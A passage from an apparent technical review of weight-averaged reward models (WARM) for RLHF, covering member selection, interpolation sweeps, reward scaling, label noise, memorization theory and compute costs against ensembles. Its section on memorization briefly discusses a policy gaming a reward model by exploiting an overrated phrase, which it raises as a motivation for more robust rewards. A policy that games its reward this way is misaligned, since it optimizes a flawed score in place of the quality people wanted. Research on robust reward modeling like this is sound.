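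A more serious concern is that some of the summaries in the ranking data came from policies of the same family and size as those later trained against the merged reward model. The selection thus used 92,000 labels for answers much like those the reward model would have to judge. A developer without such labels must rank on ordinary validation data and may choose worse members. The labels could also be added to the training set, but WARM reports no experiment comparing the two uses.

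The ranking was imperfect even so. In one best-of-N experiment, the member ranked second selected better summaries than the member ranked first.

A clean design would divide the prompts into three groups before training and never let a prompt appear in more than one:

- **Training set:** comparisons for fitting the members and the shared output layer.
- **Selection set:** comparisons for ranking members, choosing M, running the sweep and setting the scale. The answers should come from the SFT model and from a lightly optimized policy.
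- **Test set:** comparisons that the developer uses once, after fixing the merged model. Some answers should come from policies that contributed nothing to the selection set, or the test can't reveal whether the choice of members carries over to new policies.

Splitting the 92,000 comparisons in half would have reduced precision only slightly. The standard error of a 76 percent accuracy is 0.14 percentage points on the full set and 0.20 on half of it.

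### Greedy selection

The M most accurate reward models may not produce the best average. Two of them may be nearly identical, and a slightly less accurate model may correct more of their mistakes. Ramé and colleagues speculate that a greedy procedure from *Model soups* could improve on their heuristic of averaging the top M, but they did not test it.

Greedy selection starts with the most accurate member and considers the others in descending order of accuracy. It averages each candidate with the members kept so far and keeps the candidate only if accuracy on the selection set doesn't fall. Ten members require nine tests, whereas trying every possible combination would require 1,023. The procedure also tends to reject disconnected members, since adding one would usually lower the accuracy.

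Its weakness is that each decision depends on a tiny difference. If adding a sixth member changes the preferred answer on 1 percent of pairs, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.14 percentage points on a selection set of 5,000 pairs. The true change may well be smaller than that, which would make the choice to keep or reject the candidate nearly random. Bradley-Terry loss is a somewhat better criterion on small sets because it responds to changes in the size of each margin as well as its sign. With fewer than several thousand pairs, averaging the top five or six models probably works just as well.

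### The interpolation sweep

A sweep measures models whose weights lie on the straight line between those of two members. Ramé and colleagues swept four pairs, in order of increasing difference: two checkpoints of one run, two runs that differed only in data order, two runs with learning rates of 1e-4 and 4e-5, and two runs from SFT checkpoints 4,000 steps apart. In all four cases, accuracy on the out-of-distribution set stayed at or above the straight line between the endpoints' accuracies, though it ranged only from about 75.8 to 76.5 percent. In the published conference version, they also swept two reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. The curves again stayed above the line on both kinds of data, so connectivity isn't limited to summaries.

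When two models disagree on 5 percent of pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.5 points on 2,000 pairs and 0.25 points on 8,000. A sweep therefore needs about 8,000 pairs to detect a half-point dip in accuracy with reasonable confidence.

A full sweep takes less than a third of the compute needed to train one member. Six members form 15 pairs, and testing nine interior points on the line between each pair takes 135 evaluations. With 8,000 comparisons per evaluation and two answers per comparison, the sweep scores about 2.2 million answers. Training one member in the WARM experiments processed 2.6 million answers, and each training step takes about three times as much compute as scoring alone. Testing only the midpoints first takes 15 evaluations, a ninth of the full sweep.

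A dip between two members doesn't show which one causes it, but comparing all the pairs usually does. If one member has a dip with every other member, the developer should drop that member. If the members form two groups, with dips between the groups but not within them, the developer should average only the group that is more accurate on policy answers. The merged model still needs its own test, because the sweep covers only pairs.

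### The scale of the merged reward

Best-of-N only uses the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter there. In reinforcement learning it does. If merging multiplies every score by s, the penalized reward becomes

s·r − β·log(π/π_SFT) = s·[r − (β/s)·log(π/π_SFT)]

so the policy trains as if the scores were unchanged and the KL coefficient had risen from β to β/s. With s = 0.8, a coefficient of 0.01 acts like 0.0125.

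The simplified theory in WARM suggests that scores will shrink. It assumes that each run learns a given feature with probability p. An ensemble of many members then gives that feature p times its full weight, while a weight average gives it p², because the feature has to survive averaging in both the network and the output layer. For a finite number of members, the expected weight is

p² + p(1 − p)/M

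With p = 0.8 and M = 6, this is 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the ensemble. Real networks may not behave this way, and merging can even enlarge scores, as it does for some members of the toy model v·w·z. The scale of the scores therefore has to be measured.

One way to estimate s is to sample eight answers to each of several hundred prompts from the SFT model, score them with each member and with the merged model, and compute the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt. If the members' standard deviations average 1.2 and the merged model's is 0.9, s is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, and a KL coefficient of 0.01 should drop to 0.0075. The prediction ensemble also has a smaller spread than its members, because their disagreements partly cancel. If its spread on the same answers is 1.1, this cancellation accounts for the fall from 1.2 to 1.1, and merging the weights accounts for the rest.

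The scale of the reward scores also affects how to interpret results. Ramé and colleagues found that the best KL coefficient was lower for a weight average than for a single reward model. They attribute this to the weight average's resistance to overoptimization, which lets the policy move further from the SFT model before quality falls. Smaller reward scores would also lower the best coefficient. However, the coefficients they compared (0.001, 0.003 and 0.01) were about a factor of three apart, so a modest reduction in scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

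A weight average could beat a single reward model partly because its scores are smaller. Fu and colleagues found that, with an ordinary reward model, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the policy's scores from the reward model but made it win more often in comparisons judged by another language model. Capping the reward had a similar effect. Rescaling the reward by mapping its running minimum and maximum to 0 and 1 also slowed the decline in quality, without any averaging of models, but rescaling by the running mean and standard deviation did not. Researchers can rule out an effect of scale by matching the scales first, or by plotting true quality against KL divergence, as the WARM experiments do.

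### Recognizing a failed average

The prediction ensemble of the same members is the most useful reference when a merged model performs poorly. A developer only needs to run it once, on the selection set. If the ensemble also performs poorly, the problem is in the members. If only the weight average does, the problem is in the merging.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint too early | The member itself ranks far below the others | Retrain it from a later checkpoint |
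| Output layers initialized separately | Members and ensemble are accurate, but merged scores are much smaller and the loss rises toward the middle of each line | Retrain all members from one probed layer |
| One bad member | Accuracy rises when the average leaves it out | Drop it |
| Shrunken reward scale | Accuracy is normal, but the loss is higher and the policy barely moves from the SFT model | Rescale the reward or lower the KL coefficient |

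Testing for a bad member requires only two sets of weights in memory, because the average of the others is (M·merged − member) / (M − 1), where M is the number of members. In an average of six, each member moves the weights one sixth of the way from the mean of the other five toward its own. A slightly inaccurate member therefore does little harm, but one from another loss basin can move the average into a region of high loss between the basins.

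### Settings in later work and released models

Other groups have used WARM mainly as a baseline for their own methods, and their recipes for it are simpler. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, averaged six reward models, citing the WARM paper's recommendations for that number. Fu and colleagues published their code and settings.

| | Ramé and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
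|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | PaLM-XXS | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B in the main comparison |
| Starting point | SFT checkpoints | Pretrained model | SFT model |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 to 1e-4 | 3e-6 to 7e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Training length | 10,000 steps of 128 comparisons | One pass | One pass |
| Members averaged | Best 2, best 6 or all 10 | 5 | 6 |

Two differences could make these baselines weaker than the original method. In the WARM experiments, a six-member average used the best six of ten models, so training six and averaging them all leaves out the selection step. Fu and colleagues trained five models and averaged them all. Their test set had only 256 examples, far too few for ranking members, since an accuracy of 70 percent would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

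The experiments also differ in training length. The WARM runs processed 1.28 million comparisons drawn from a dataset of 123,000 posts, more than ten per post, whereas the other two groups made one pass over their data. A single pass gives each member less opportunity to memorize individual labels. Averaging benefits from disagreement among members, some of which arises because they memorize different mistakes. Longer training could therefore make averaging look more useful than it would be for a developer who stops after one pass. None of these experiments varied the number of passes while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed.

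There is little evidence about the use of weight-averaged reward models in released models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and credits part of their improvement to a new post-training recipe. According to *(논문 요약) Gemma 3 Technical Report (Paper)*, a third party's Korean-language summary, the reinforcement learning stage used a weight-averaged model for its rewards. The summary lists three sources of reward: human feedback, feedback from running code, and known answers to math problems. Only human feedback clearly requires a learned reward model, so averaging was most likely used there. If the summary is right, the method was practical enough for a production model, but it is hard to tell how much it helped, because Gemma 3 also relied on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

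## What averaging does to label noise and distribution shift

Averaging can only remove errors that differ between training runs, so how much it helps a reward model depends on where the errors come from. When a policy writes answers unlike those in the training data, the scores from separate runs tend to differ more, and both an ensemble and a weight average cancel part of the difference. When some training labels are wrong, every run trains on the same wrong labels, and the two methods behave differently.

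### Variance on unfamiliar answers

Two reward models that train on the same comparisons in a different order will give the same answer somewhat different scores. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out how much of this variation a weight average removes. Their method, DiWA, averages image classifiers from separate training runs, and WARM later took over much of its recipe. For squared error and M members from the same kind of run, the expected error of the weight average on one input is

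error = bias² + var/M + [(M − 1)/M]·cov + O(Δ²)

The bias is the gap between the correct value and the mean prediction over all possible runs. The variance (var) measures how far one run's prediction deviates from that mean, and the covariance (cov) measures how far two runs' predictions deviate from it together. Δ is the largest distance between any member's weights and the average. Without the last term, the formula gives the error of a prediction ensemble, so this term accounts for the second-order difference in the Taylor expansion above.

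A made-up example shows why this matters under distribution shift. Suppose that on familiar answers the squared bias is 0.10, the variance 0.05 and the covariance 0.04. Averaging six members then lowers the error from 0.15 to 0.14. If on unfamiliar answers the variance rises to 0.30 and the covariance to 0.15, while the squared bias stays the same, averaging lowers the error from 0.40 to 0.275, nearly a third.

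The variance does rise on unfamiliar inputs, at least in a simplified setting. Ramé and colleagues treated a very wide network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which a function K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. If the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on are unlike one another, and each has similarity λ to itself, the variance at a new input x is

var(x) = K(x, x) − [K(x, x₁)² + K(x, x₂)² + …] / λ

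Let K(x, x) and λ both be 1. If an answer has a similarity of 0.9 to one training example and 0 to the rest, its score has a variance of 0.19. If the similarity is only 0.3, the variance is 0.91. Training determines the scores of answers close to the training data, but the scores of other answers depend largely on chance, and optimization moves the policy toward those answers.

Averaging leaves the bias unchanged. The DiWA analysis divides the bias under distribution shift into two main parts. Correlation shift means that the correct output for the same input has changed. Support mismatch means that the new inputs are unlike any in training and the mean prediction for them is wrong. Correlation shift in this strict sense should be a minor problem for reward models, because a labeler would judge a given summary the same way whoever wrote it. Support mismatch is more serious. If every run has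 learned that longer summaries are better, their mean score for a rambling 500-word summary will be too high, however many runs the developer averages.

In the DiWA experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained image classifiers on clip art, product pictures and photographs, then tested them on artworks. A single classifier reached 62.9 percent accuracy. Combining 20 of them gave these results:

| Training of the 20 classifiers | Weight average | Ensemble |
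|---|---|---|
| Same initial output layer, mild range of settings | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different initial output layers, mild range | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Same initial output layer, extreme range | 56.6% | 64.3% |

The weight average scored 4.4 points higher than a single classifier and 1.2 points higher than the ensemble of the same models. But the models in an ensemble don't need matching output layers, and an ensemble of models with different output layers did as well as the best weight average. Averaging failed on a set of colored digits in which the link between color and digit reverses at test time, as expected from the analysis of correlation shift.

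Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, varied the number of shortcuts that models could learn. They attached 32 colored patches to each handwritten digit. Every patch predicted the digit perfectly in training but was unreliable in testing. Under one fairly strong shift, accuracy was 49.3 percent for a single network, 56.0 percent for an ensemble of two and 64.9 percent for an ensemble of 16. The networks had learned different subsets of the patches, so their mistakes partly canceled. When there was only one patch to learn, an ensemble of 16 did no better than a single network.

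### Accuracy on summaries from other policies

The gains were much smaller for reward models. In the WARM sweeps described above, Ramé and colleagues also mixed the scores of each pair of reward models and tested these ensembles on the same 92,000 comparisons. Both the ensembles and the weight mixtures were about 75.8 to 76.5 percent accurate. Averaging two models improved accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point, and the full range of 0.7 points is only about 640 comparisons.

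The weight average was only slightly more accurate than the ensemble. This is good evidence that a developer can replace a two-member ensemble with one merged model without losing accuracy, but weak evidence that the merged model is better.

The small gain over the individual members is probably real. If two models disagree on 5 percent of the comparisons, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.07 points, so a gain of 0.3 points would be more than four standard errors. But this standard error only accounts for the choice of test comparisons. Ramé and colleagues tested only one pair of reward models of each kind, and another pair might gain more or less.

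Using a larger model helped far more than averaging. The larger control reward model scored 80.1 percent on the same comparisons, and averaging two small reward models closed at most about a sixth of the gap between the small models and the control.

Pairwise accuracy may understate the benefit of averaging because it gives every comparison equal weight. A reward model that badly overrates one answer in a thousand loses almost no accuracy, but best-of-N sampling with N = 1000 can select that answer, and reinforcement learning can teach the policy to produce similar ones. Experiments that optimize a policy are needed to test whether averaging removes such errors.

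The 92,000 test comparisons measure how well a reward model handles new writers, but they also can't reveal mistakes that the labeler makes consistently. The same large PaLM model labeled both the training and test comparisons. It ran without random sampling, so it would give the same label to the same comparison every time. If its labels favored long summaries, this bias would appear in both datasets, and a reward model that copied it would score higher on the test.

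### Training with a quarter of the labels swapped

To study wrong labels, Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25 percent of the training comparisons. This is heavy noise, since two labelers who independently made mistakes at that rate would agree 62.5 percent of the time, while the InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time.

Random swaps don't by themselves teach a reward model the wrong order. Suppose labelers prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and a share q of all labels is then swapped. In the training data, A wins with probability

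P′ = (1 − q)P + q(1 − P) = q + (1 − 2q)P

With P = 0.9 and q = 0.25, P′ is 0.70. The Bradley-Terry model represents P as a score difference of 2.20 and P′ as a difference of 0.85, so the swaps shrink the margin but A still scores higher. As long as q is below one half, P′ is above one half whenever P is. With unlimited data, a reward model would learn smaller margins and the same ranking.

Label noise does damage because the data is finite. A reward model that trains on the same comparisons many times can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones, and the weight changes that store them also alter its scores for other answers. The WARM runs drew more than ten comparisons per post in the dataset, so the models had ample opportunity to memorize labels.

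Ramé and colleagues measured accuracy separately on four kinds of comparison. On the swapped training pairs, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label, so a lower figure is better. The ranges below cover the two members in their main example and all the mixtures between them.

| Comparisons | Accuracy | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45 to 49% | Clearly lower |
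| Training pairs with original labels | 89.4 to 90.2% | Slightly lower |
| Held-out pairs like the training data | 76.6 to 77.8% | Similar or slightly higher |
| Pairs from other policies | 70.8 to 71.6% | Slightly higher |

The members agreed with nearly half of the swapped labels. A model that ranked 77 percent of unseen pairs correctly and had memorized nothing would agree with only 23 percent, so the members had memorized a good deal. The weight average reproduced fewer swapped labels than the ensemble did. It also fitted the correct training labels slightly less well, as expected if it had simply memorized fewer labels of both kinds.

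Other pairs of members showed the same pattern. On swapped labels, the weight average scored up to about six points below the ensemble, while its advantage on new data was at most about two points and usually smaller. The WARM paper calls the weight average "far better" than the ensemble on summaries from other policies, which overstates a difference of less than one point in the main example. Swapping the labels had lowered accuracy on those summaries from roughly 76 to 71 percent, and averaging two members recovered less than one point of that loss.

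Results from eight more pairs suggest that how much the members memorize matters at least as much as how they are combined. The share of swapped labels that the models reproduced ranged from 32 percent in one pair to more than 55 percent in another. The pair that memorized least reached about 72 percent accuracy on summaries from other policies, among the best results, while the pair that memorized most ranged from 69 to 71.5 percent. A lower learning rate, more dropout or fewer training steps could all reduce memorization in a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues did not test whether one reward model tuned this way would match the average, so a developer with noisy labels should try that first, as it costs less.

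### Why a weight average memorizes less

The DiWA decomposition can't account for the difference between the two methods because it assumes noiseless labels and treats the weight average as an ensemble plus a small remainder. To explain the difference, WARM uses a simplified network from Lin and colleagues.

Let y be 1 if the first answer in a comparison is better and −1 if the second is. The input contains several features, each of which points toward y. The network has two layers. One layer selects features, with a switch fⱼ that equals 1 if a run learned feature j and 0 if it didn't. The other layer gives a weight to each selected feature, and with unlimited training data the best weight is also fⱼ, if every feature has a strength of 1. The contribution of feature j to the score is the product of the two layers:

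y·fⱼ·fⱼ = y·fⱼ

The equality holds because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Now combine M members, K of which learned feature j. The ensemble averages the product, while the weight average first averages each layer and then multiplies:

weight in the ensemble = K/M

weight in the weight average = (K/M)·(K/M) = (K/M)²

If each run learns the feature with probability p, K/M approaches p as the number of members grows, so the feature's weight approaches p in the ensemble and p² in the weight average. Two features with p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 therefore have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the ensemble, a ratio of 4 to 1, and 0.64 and 0.04 in the weight average, a ratio of 16 to 1. Ramé and colleagues argue that most runs learn the general patterns behind preferences, while each run memorizes individual labels differently, so squaring the weights mainly suppresses memorization.

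The WARM paper derives only the limit of many members. For a finite number, K has a binomial distribution with mean Mp and variance Mp(1 − p), so the average of K² is M²p² + Mp(1 − p). Dividing by M² gives the expected weight used earlier to discuss the reward scale:

p² + p(1 − p)/M

| Members | Weight at p = 0.8 | Weight at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 |
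| 6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 12 |
| No limit | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |

The experiment with swapped labels combined two members at a time, so the theory predicts a ratio of 6 instead of 16. Six members would raise the ratio only to 10.

Weight averaging can undo a memorized mistake. Suppose two members train on a comparison whose label was swapped. Features that both members learned favor the better answer by 1 point, but each member has also memorized the swapped label through a private feature that favors the worse answer by 1.8 points. Each member therefore scores the worse answer 0.8 points higher, and so does their ensemble. In the weight average, each private feature keeps a quarter of its strength, so together they favor the worse answer by 0.9 points, and the better answer scores 0.1 points higher.

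The same arithmetic explains the lower accuracy on correctly labeled training pairs. If the common features favor the wrong answer and the members got the comparison right only by memorizing it, averaging removes the memorized correction too.

Lin and colleagues observed something similar in image classification, where averaging the weights of a pretrained and a fine-tuned model produced a model that correctly classified many images both had misclassified. Their explanation requires at least three classes. One model may mistake a dog for a cow because of the grass behind it, and the other may mistake it for a camel because of its brown fur. The averaged model then chooses "dog" because it is the second choice of both. A comparison between two answers has only two outcomes, so when both members of an ensemble choose the worse answer, the ensemble must choose it too. A weight average of reward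 models can avoid this error only because averaging reduces the weight of private features.

This reduction could also matter for reward hacking. Suppose one of six members has a private feature that overrates a certain phrase by 3 points. The ensemble would overrate the phrase by 0.5 points and the weight average by about 0.08, so a policy would gain little by using it. Ramé and colleagues similarly argue that weaker private features make the reward smoother, meaning that small changes in wording change the score less. This should stabilize reinforcement learning. They support the argument with earlier research on reinforcement learning, and the theory makes it plausible, but accuracy on fixed comparisons can't confirm it.

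### Where the explanation falls short

The simplified network differs from a real reward model in three important ways. First, its features are orthogonal, so none overlap. In real text, length, bullet points and thoroughness do overlap, so a feature that only one member learned can still gain support from the other members' output layers. Second, the network has only two layers, which are linear apart from the switches. Third, it has unlimited training data, which is an awkward assumption in an explanation of memorization because memorizing labels would not help a model with unlimited data. The theory treats a memorized label as one more feature that a run may or may not learn, without explaining how noisy data produce it.

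Taken literally, the theory also greatly overestimates the effect in deep networks. Ramé and colleagues note that with L layers, p² would become p^L. In a 12-layer network, a feature that 80 percent of runs learned would keep only 7 percent of its strength. An averaged model that lost this much could hardly match the ensemble's accuracy.

Lin and colleagues provide a more realistic version for fine-tuned models. Let a₀ and b₀ be the pretrained weights of two successive layers, and let member i change them by aᵢ and bᵢ. Ignoring the activation function between the layers, the member computes

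(b₀ + bᵢ)(a₀ + aᵢ) = b₀a₀ + b₀aᵢ + bᵢa₀ + bᵢaᵢ

The ensemble and the weight average treat the first three terms identically. Only the last one, the product of two changes, comes out differently. For two members,

weight average − ensemble = −¼(b₁ − b₂)(a₁ − a₂)

If fine-tuning changes each of two layers by about 10 percent, the terms that contain only one layer's change add up to 20 percent of the original output, and the term that multiplies the two changes is 1 percent. The theory's squared weights apply only to that 1 percent. The difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions also disappears if the members made the same change to either layer.

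This fits the experiments better. With clean labels, the members probably needed fairly small, similar weight changes, and the weight average and ensemble gave nearly the same results. Memorizing thousands of swapped labels probably required larger changes that differed between runs, which would explain the wider gap WARM found between the two methods. Ramé and colleagues did not measure the size of the weight changes in either experiment, so this is a guess.

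A rough calculation shows that private features can explain little of the error on new comparisons. If they were the only cause, they would act as random noise with variance v in each member. The ensemble of two members would reduce the variance to v/2, and the weight average, which keeps a quarter of each private feature, would reduce it to v/8. If the noise is normally distributed, a member with 77 percent accuracy has an average margin of 0.74 standard deviations. The ensemble would then reach 85 percent accuracy and the weight average 98 percent, but the measured gains were usually below one point. Nearly all errors on new comparisons must therefore come from features that the members share, or from comparisons that none of them can judge.

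Even in simulations that satisfy the assumptions, the weight average beats the ensemble only slightly. Lin and colleagues simulated pairs of models that learned some valid features and some spurious ones, meaning features that predict the label in training but often fail under shift:

| Features learned by each model | Features in common | One model | Ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
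| 2 valid, 3 spurious | None | 86.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 2 valid, 3 spurious | 1 valid, 1 spurious | about 86% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| 5 valid, 20 spurious | 4 valid, 1 spurious | about 94% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The weight average gained most when the models shared mainly valid features. Squaring gives more relative weight to features the models share, whether valid or spurious. According to the formulas in the same paper, if two models with 5 valid and 20 spurious features shared 10 of the spurious features and none of the valid ones, the weight average would do worse than both the ensemble and either model alone.

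WARM's argument depends on the empirical claim that features most runs learn tend to be valid. Ramé and colleagues compare this to research on invariance, which looks for features that predict the label across several datasets. But the members of a weight average all train on the same comparisons. A feature that every run learns appears despite changes in data order, learning rate and dropout, which is much weaker evidence of validity than appearing despite a change of dataset.

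Some valid features will also be rare. Spotting an invented detail in a fluent summary requires checking the summary against the post, which is harder to learn than a preference for clear sentences. If only one run in six learned to do this, the ability would keep a sixth of its strength in the ensemble and a thirty-sixth in the weight average. The expected loss is smaller when most members learn the feature, but averaging weakens a rare skill just as it weakens a memorized label. A developer who cares about a particular ability should test the members and the merged model on comparisons that require it, since losing it would hardly change overall accuracy.

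### Members with different score scales

The theory also assumes that the members' scores have similar scales. Lin and colleagues considered two models that share no features, one with larger weights in both layers. If its weights are more than √5 times as large, its scores are more than five times as large, and it dominates the average. Accuracy under a strong shift is then more than 3.4 points lower than with a balanced average, and most of the benefit of having two models is lost.

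Noisy labels could create such an imbalance in reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss on a memorized comparison keeps falling as the margin grows, so a member that has memorized more labels may have larger scores. That member would then dominate the average even though its scores are the least reliable. Comparing the spread of each member's scores before merging, as in the rescaling step above, would reveal this.

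Label smoothing is a possible remedy. It replaces the target of 1 for the preferred answer with, say, 0.9. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, so training does not push the margin of a memorized comparison any higher. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an image model with label smoothing and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and then averaged it with its pretrained version. Mean accuracy on five shifted test sets rose from 63.0 to 64.9 percent. Much of the gain appeared to come from matching the two models' confidence more closely, because scaling down the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model before averaging worked almost as well. Mixup is harder to apply to text than to images, but label smoothing can be applied to reward models without changing the data.

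### Random swaps and real labeling errors

Real labelers don't make mistakes at random, and this limits what the experiment with swapped labels can show. Suppose labelers prefer a short answer to a long one 60 percent of the time when they read carefully. If a random 25 percent of labels is swapped, the short answer still wins 55 percent of the time in the training data. If labelers instead skip the reading in 25 percent of comparisons and choose the longer answer, the short answer wins only 0.75 × 0.6 = 45 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these labels will rank the long answer higher even with unlimited data.

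If the labels consistently favor longer responses, every member would learn the same preference for length. The probability p that a member learns this feature is then close to 1, so the feature keeps nearly its full weight in both the ensemble and the weight average. Randomly swapped labels are therefore close to the best case for WARM, because they have no shared pattern and a model can only memorize them individually.

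The difference also appears in practice. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model on 70,000 comparisons, then had a language model write longer and shorter versions of the same answers with the same content. A reward model unaffected by length would score each version higher about half the time. The ordinary model's preferences split 24.6% to 75.4%, which they interpret as length bias.

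Lu and colleagues change how a single reward model is trained. A separate small model tries to reconstruct the prompt from an answer, and the loss includes its reconstruction error, which pushes the reward model to consider how well the answer fits the prompt. The split between the longer and shorter versions became 48 to 52. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. Lu and colleagues did not compare their method with WARM because WARM requires training several reward models, so their results don't show which works better. The two could also be combined, since their method targets errors that all runs share and WARM targets errors that differ between runs.

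Members that train on different comparisons should differ more in what they memorize. The WARM paper cites *Fuse to Forget* by Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) as earlier evidence that averaging weights can reduce memorization and bias. As Ramé and colleagues point out, the networks in that research trained on different datasets. If only one of six members trains on a wrong label, the other five can't memorize it, so the label should have little influence on the average. In WARM, all members train on every wrong label, which makes the reduction in memorization more surprising and probably smaller.

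A developer can test for memorization before training several models to average. In a trial run, the developer swaps a random 5 percent of the training labels, records which ones, and trains a reward model. The developer then compares how often the model agrees with the swapped labels to its error rate on held-out pairs. If the error rate is 25 percent and the model agrees with 26 percent of the swapped labels, it has memorized almost nothing, and the squared weights have almost nothing to suppress. If it agrees with 45 percent, shorter training or a lower learning rate is the easiest fix to try, and the developer can use a second trial run to check whether averaging removes the remaining memorization. With 5,000 swapped labels, the standard error of the agreement rate is below one percentage point.

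## What a weight average costs and gives up compared with an ensemble

On clean labels, a weight average ranks answers about as well as an ensemble of the same members, so the choice between them depends largely on how much compute and memory each needs. Unlike a weight average, an ensemble can also lower the reward where its members disagree, and it can combine models with different architectures or pretraining.

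### Memory, scoring and training

In an ensemble of five reward models with 7 billion parameters each, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights of one member fill 14 GB. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one member needs about 2 × 7×10⁹ × 1,000 = 1.4×10¹³ operations to score a prompt and answer totaling 1,000 tokens.

| | Ensemble of five | Weight average of five |
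|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 70 GB | 14 GB |
| Operations to score a million answers | 7×10¹⁹ | 1.4×10¹⁹ |
| Training runs | 5 | 5 |

The ensemble's weights alone nearly fill the memory of an 80 GB processor. If the processor sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, scoring a million answers takes about 49 hours with the ensemble and 10 with the weight-averaged model. Storing the weights at 8 bits would halve the memory they need in both cases.

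A long reinforcement learning run needs far more than a million scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 steps with 512 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or about 400 million answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, scoring them would take roughly 4,000 processor-hours with the weight average and 20,000 with the ensemble.

A weight average and an ensemble take the same compute to train. If training on an answer takes three times the compute of scoring it, five training runs over 100,000 comparisons take as much compute as scoring 3 million answers with one model. That is less than 1 percent of the scoring in the long run above. For a developer who only wants to rank 100,000 answers once, however, training takes most of the compute, and averaging saves about a tenth of the total. The extra members need no additional training if a hyperparameter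 search has already produced them and they pass the interpolation sweep.

### When the saving matters

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its answers one token at a time, whereas a reward model reads a finished answer in a single pass. Writing therefore takes most of the time, more than 68.4 percent according to *RLHFSpec* (2025). If scoring with one model takes a share s of each training step, and the M members of an ensemble run one after another on the same hardware, the ensemble makes the step longer by a factor of

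1 + (M − 1)s

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives illustrative timings for a 70-billion-parameter policy in which scoring takes 5 to 8 seconds of a 50 to 75 second step, or about a tenth. At that share, replacing a single reward model with an ensemble of five would make the step about 40 percent longer. If scoring took 1 percent of the step, the ensemble would add only 4 percent.

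The reward model's share of training time shrinks as answers get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generating answers took 84 to 91 percent of the time when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 percent at 32,000 or more. Everything else then takes less than 5 percent, so using an ensemble of five reward models instead of one would add less than 20 percent to the total time. Some runs don't use a reward model. In a run that rewarded verifiably correct answers, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) recorded 0.003 hours of reward computation, or about 11 seconds, over 150 steps.

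Published timings of reward models are scarce. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of training speed did not time scoring separately, so developers should time their own runs.

Scoring can also overlap with writing. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes a run in which each step took 40 seconds to write the answers, 60 for a language model to grade them and 15 to update the policy, or 115 seconds in sequence. Sending each answer to the grader as soon as it was finished would reduce this to max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds. By the same formula, scoring adds no time if it takes no longer than the writing. In the 70-billion-parameter example, five members would need 25 to 40 seconds to score the answers and the writing takes 30 to 45, so an ensemble on separate hardware could just keep up, with the developer paying for more processors instead of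 a longer run.

In practice, scoring during the writing removes only part of the added time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), an extra scoring stage lengthened the training step of a 7-billion-parameter model from 156 to 289 seconds, or to 196 seconds when it ran alongside the writing.

Best-of-N sampling benefits more from a reward model that needs little compute, because there is no policy update and the scoring is repeated for every request. If the policy and the members are the same size, writing an answer and scoring it once take about the same number of operations. Replacing a single reward model with an ensemble of five then triples the total, from two units to six. Ramé and colleagues limited their ensembles to two members "for computational reasons", even with their small models, so they never compared their six-member average with a six-member ensemble.

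### Cheaper routes to a single model

A weight average still requires several training runs. Averaging checkpoints from a single run avoids this but improved results less in the WARM experiments. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) also use a single run, but they expand part of the reward model into parallel copies, train the copies together, and merge them back.

The copies are of the feed-forward networks, the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately. The method has three steps:

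1. **Expand.** Starting from the SFT model, copy the feed-forward network in each chosen layer eight times. One copy is the shared expert and the other seven are routed experts.
2. **Train.** Train the whole model on the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Every token passes through the shared expert, and a small added network, the router, also sends it to m of the seven others.
3. **Merge.** Average the eight experts' weights into a single feed-forward network, which restores the original size and architecture.

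During training, the layer's output for a token with input u is

α·FFN₀(u) + (1 − α)·[π₁·FFN₁(u) + … + π₇·FFN₇(u)]

where FFN₀ is the shared expert, α is its fixed weight, normally 0.75, and the router sets π₁ to π₇, which add up to 1 and are zero for the experts it didn't choose. The merged weights are

Θ = α·Θ₀ + (1 − α)·[w₁·Θ₁ + … + w₇·Θ₇]

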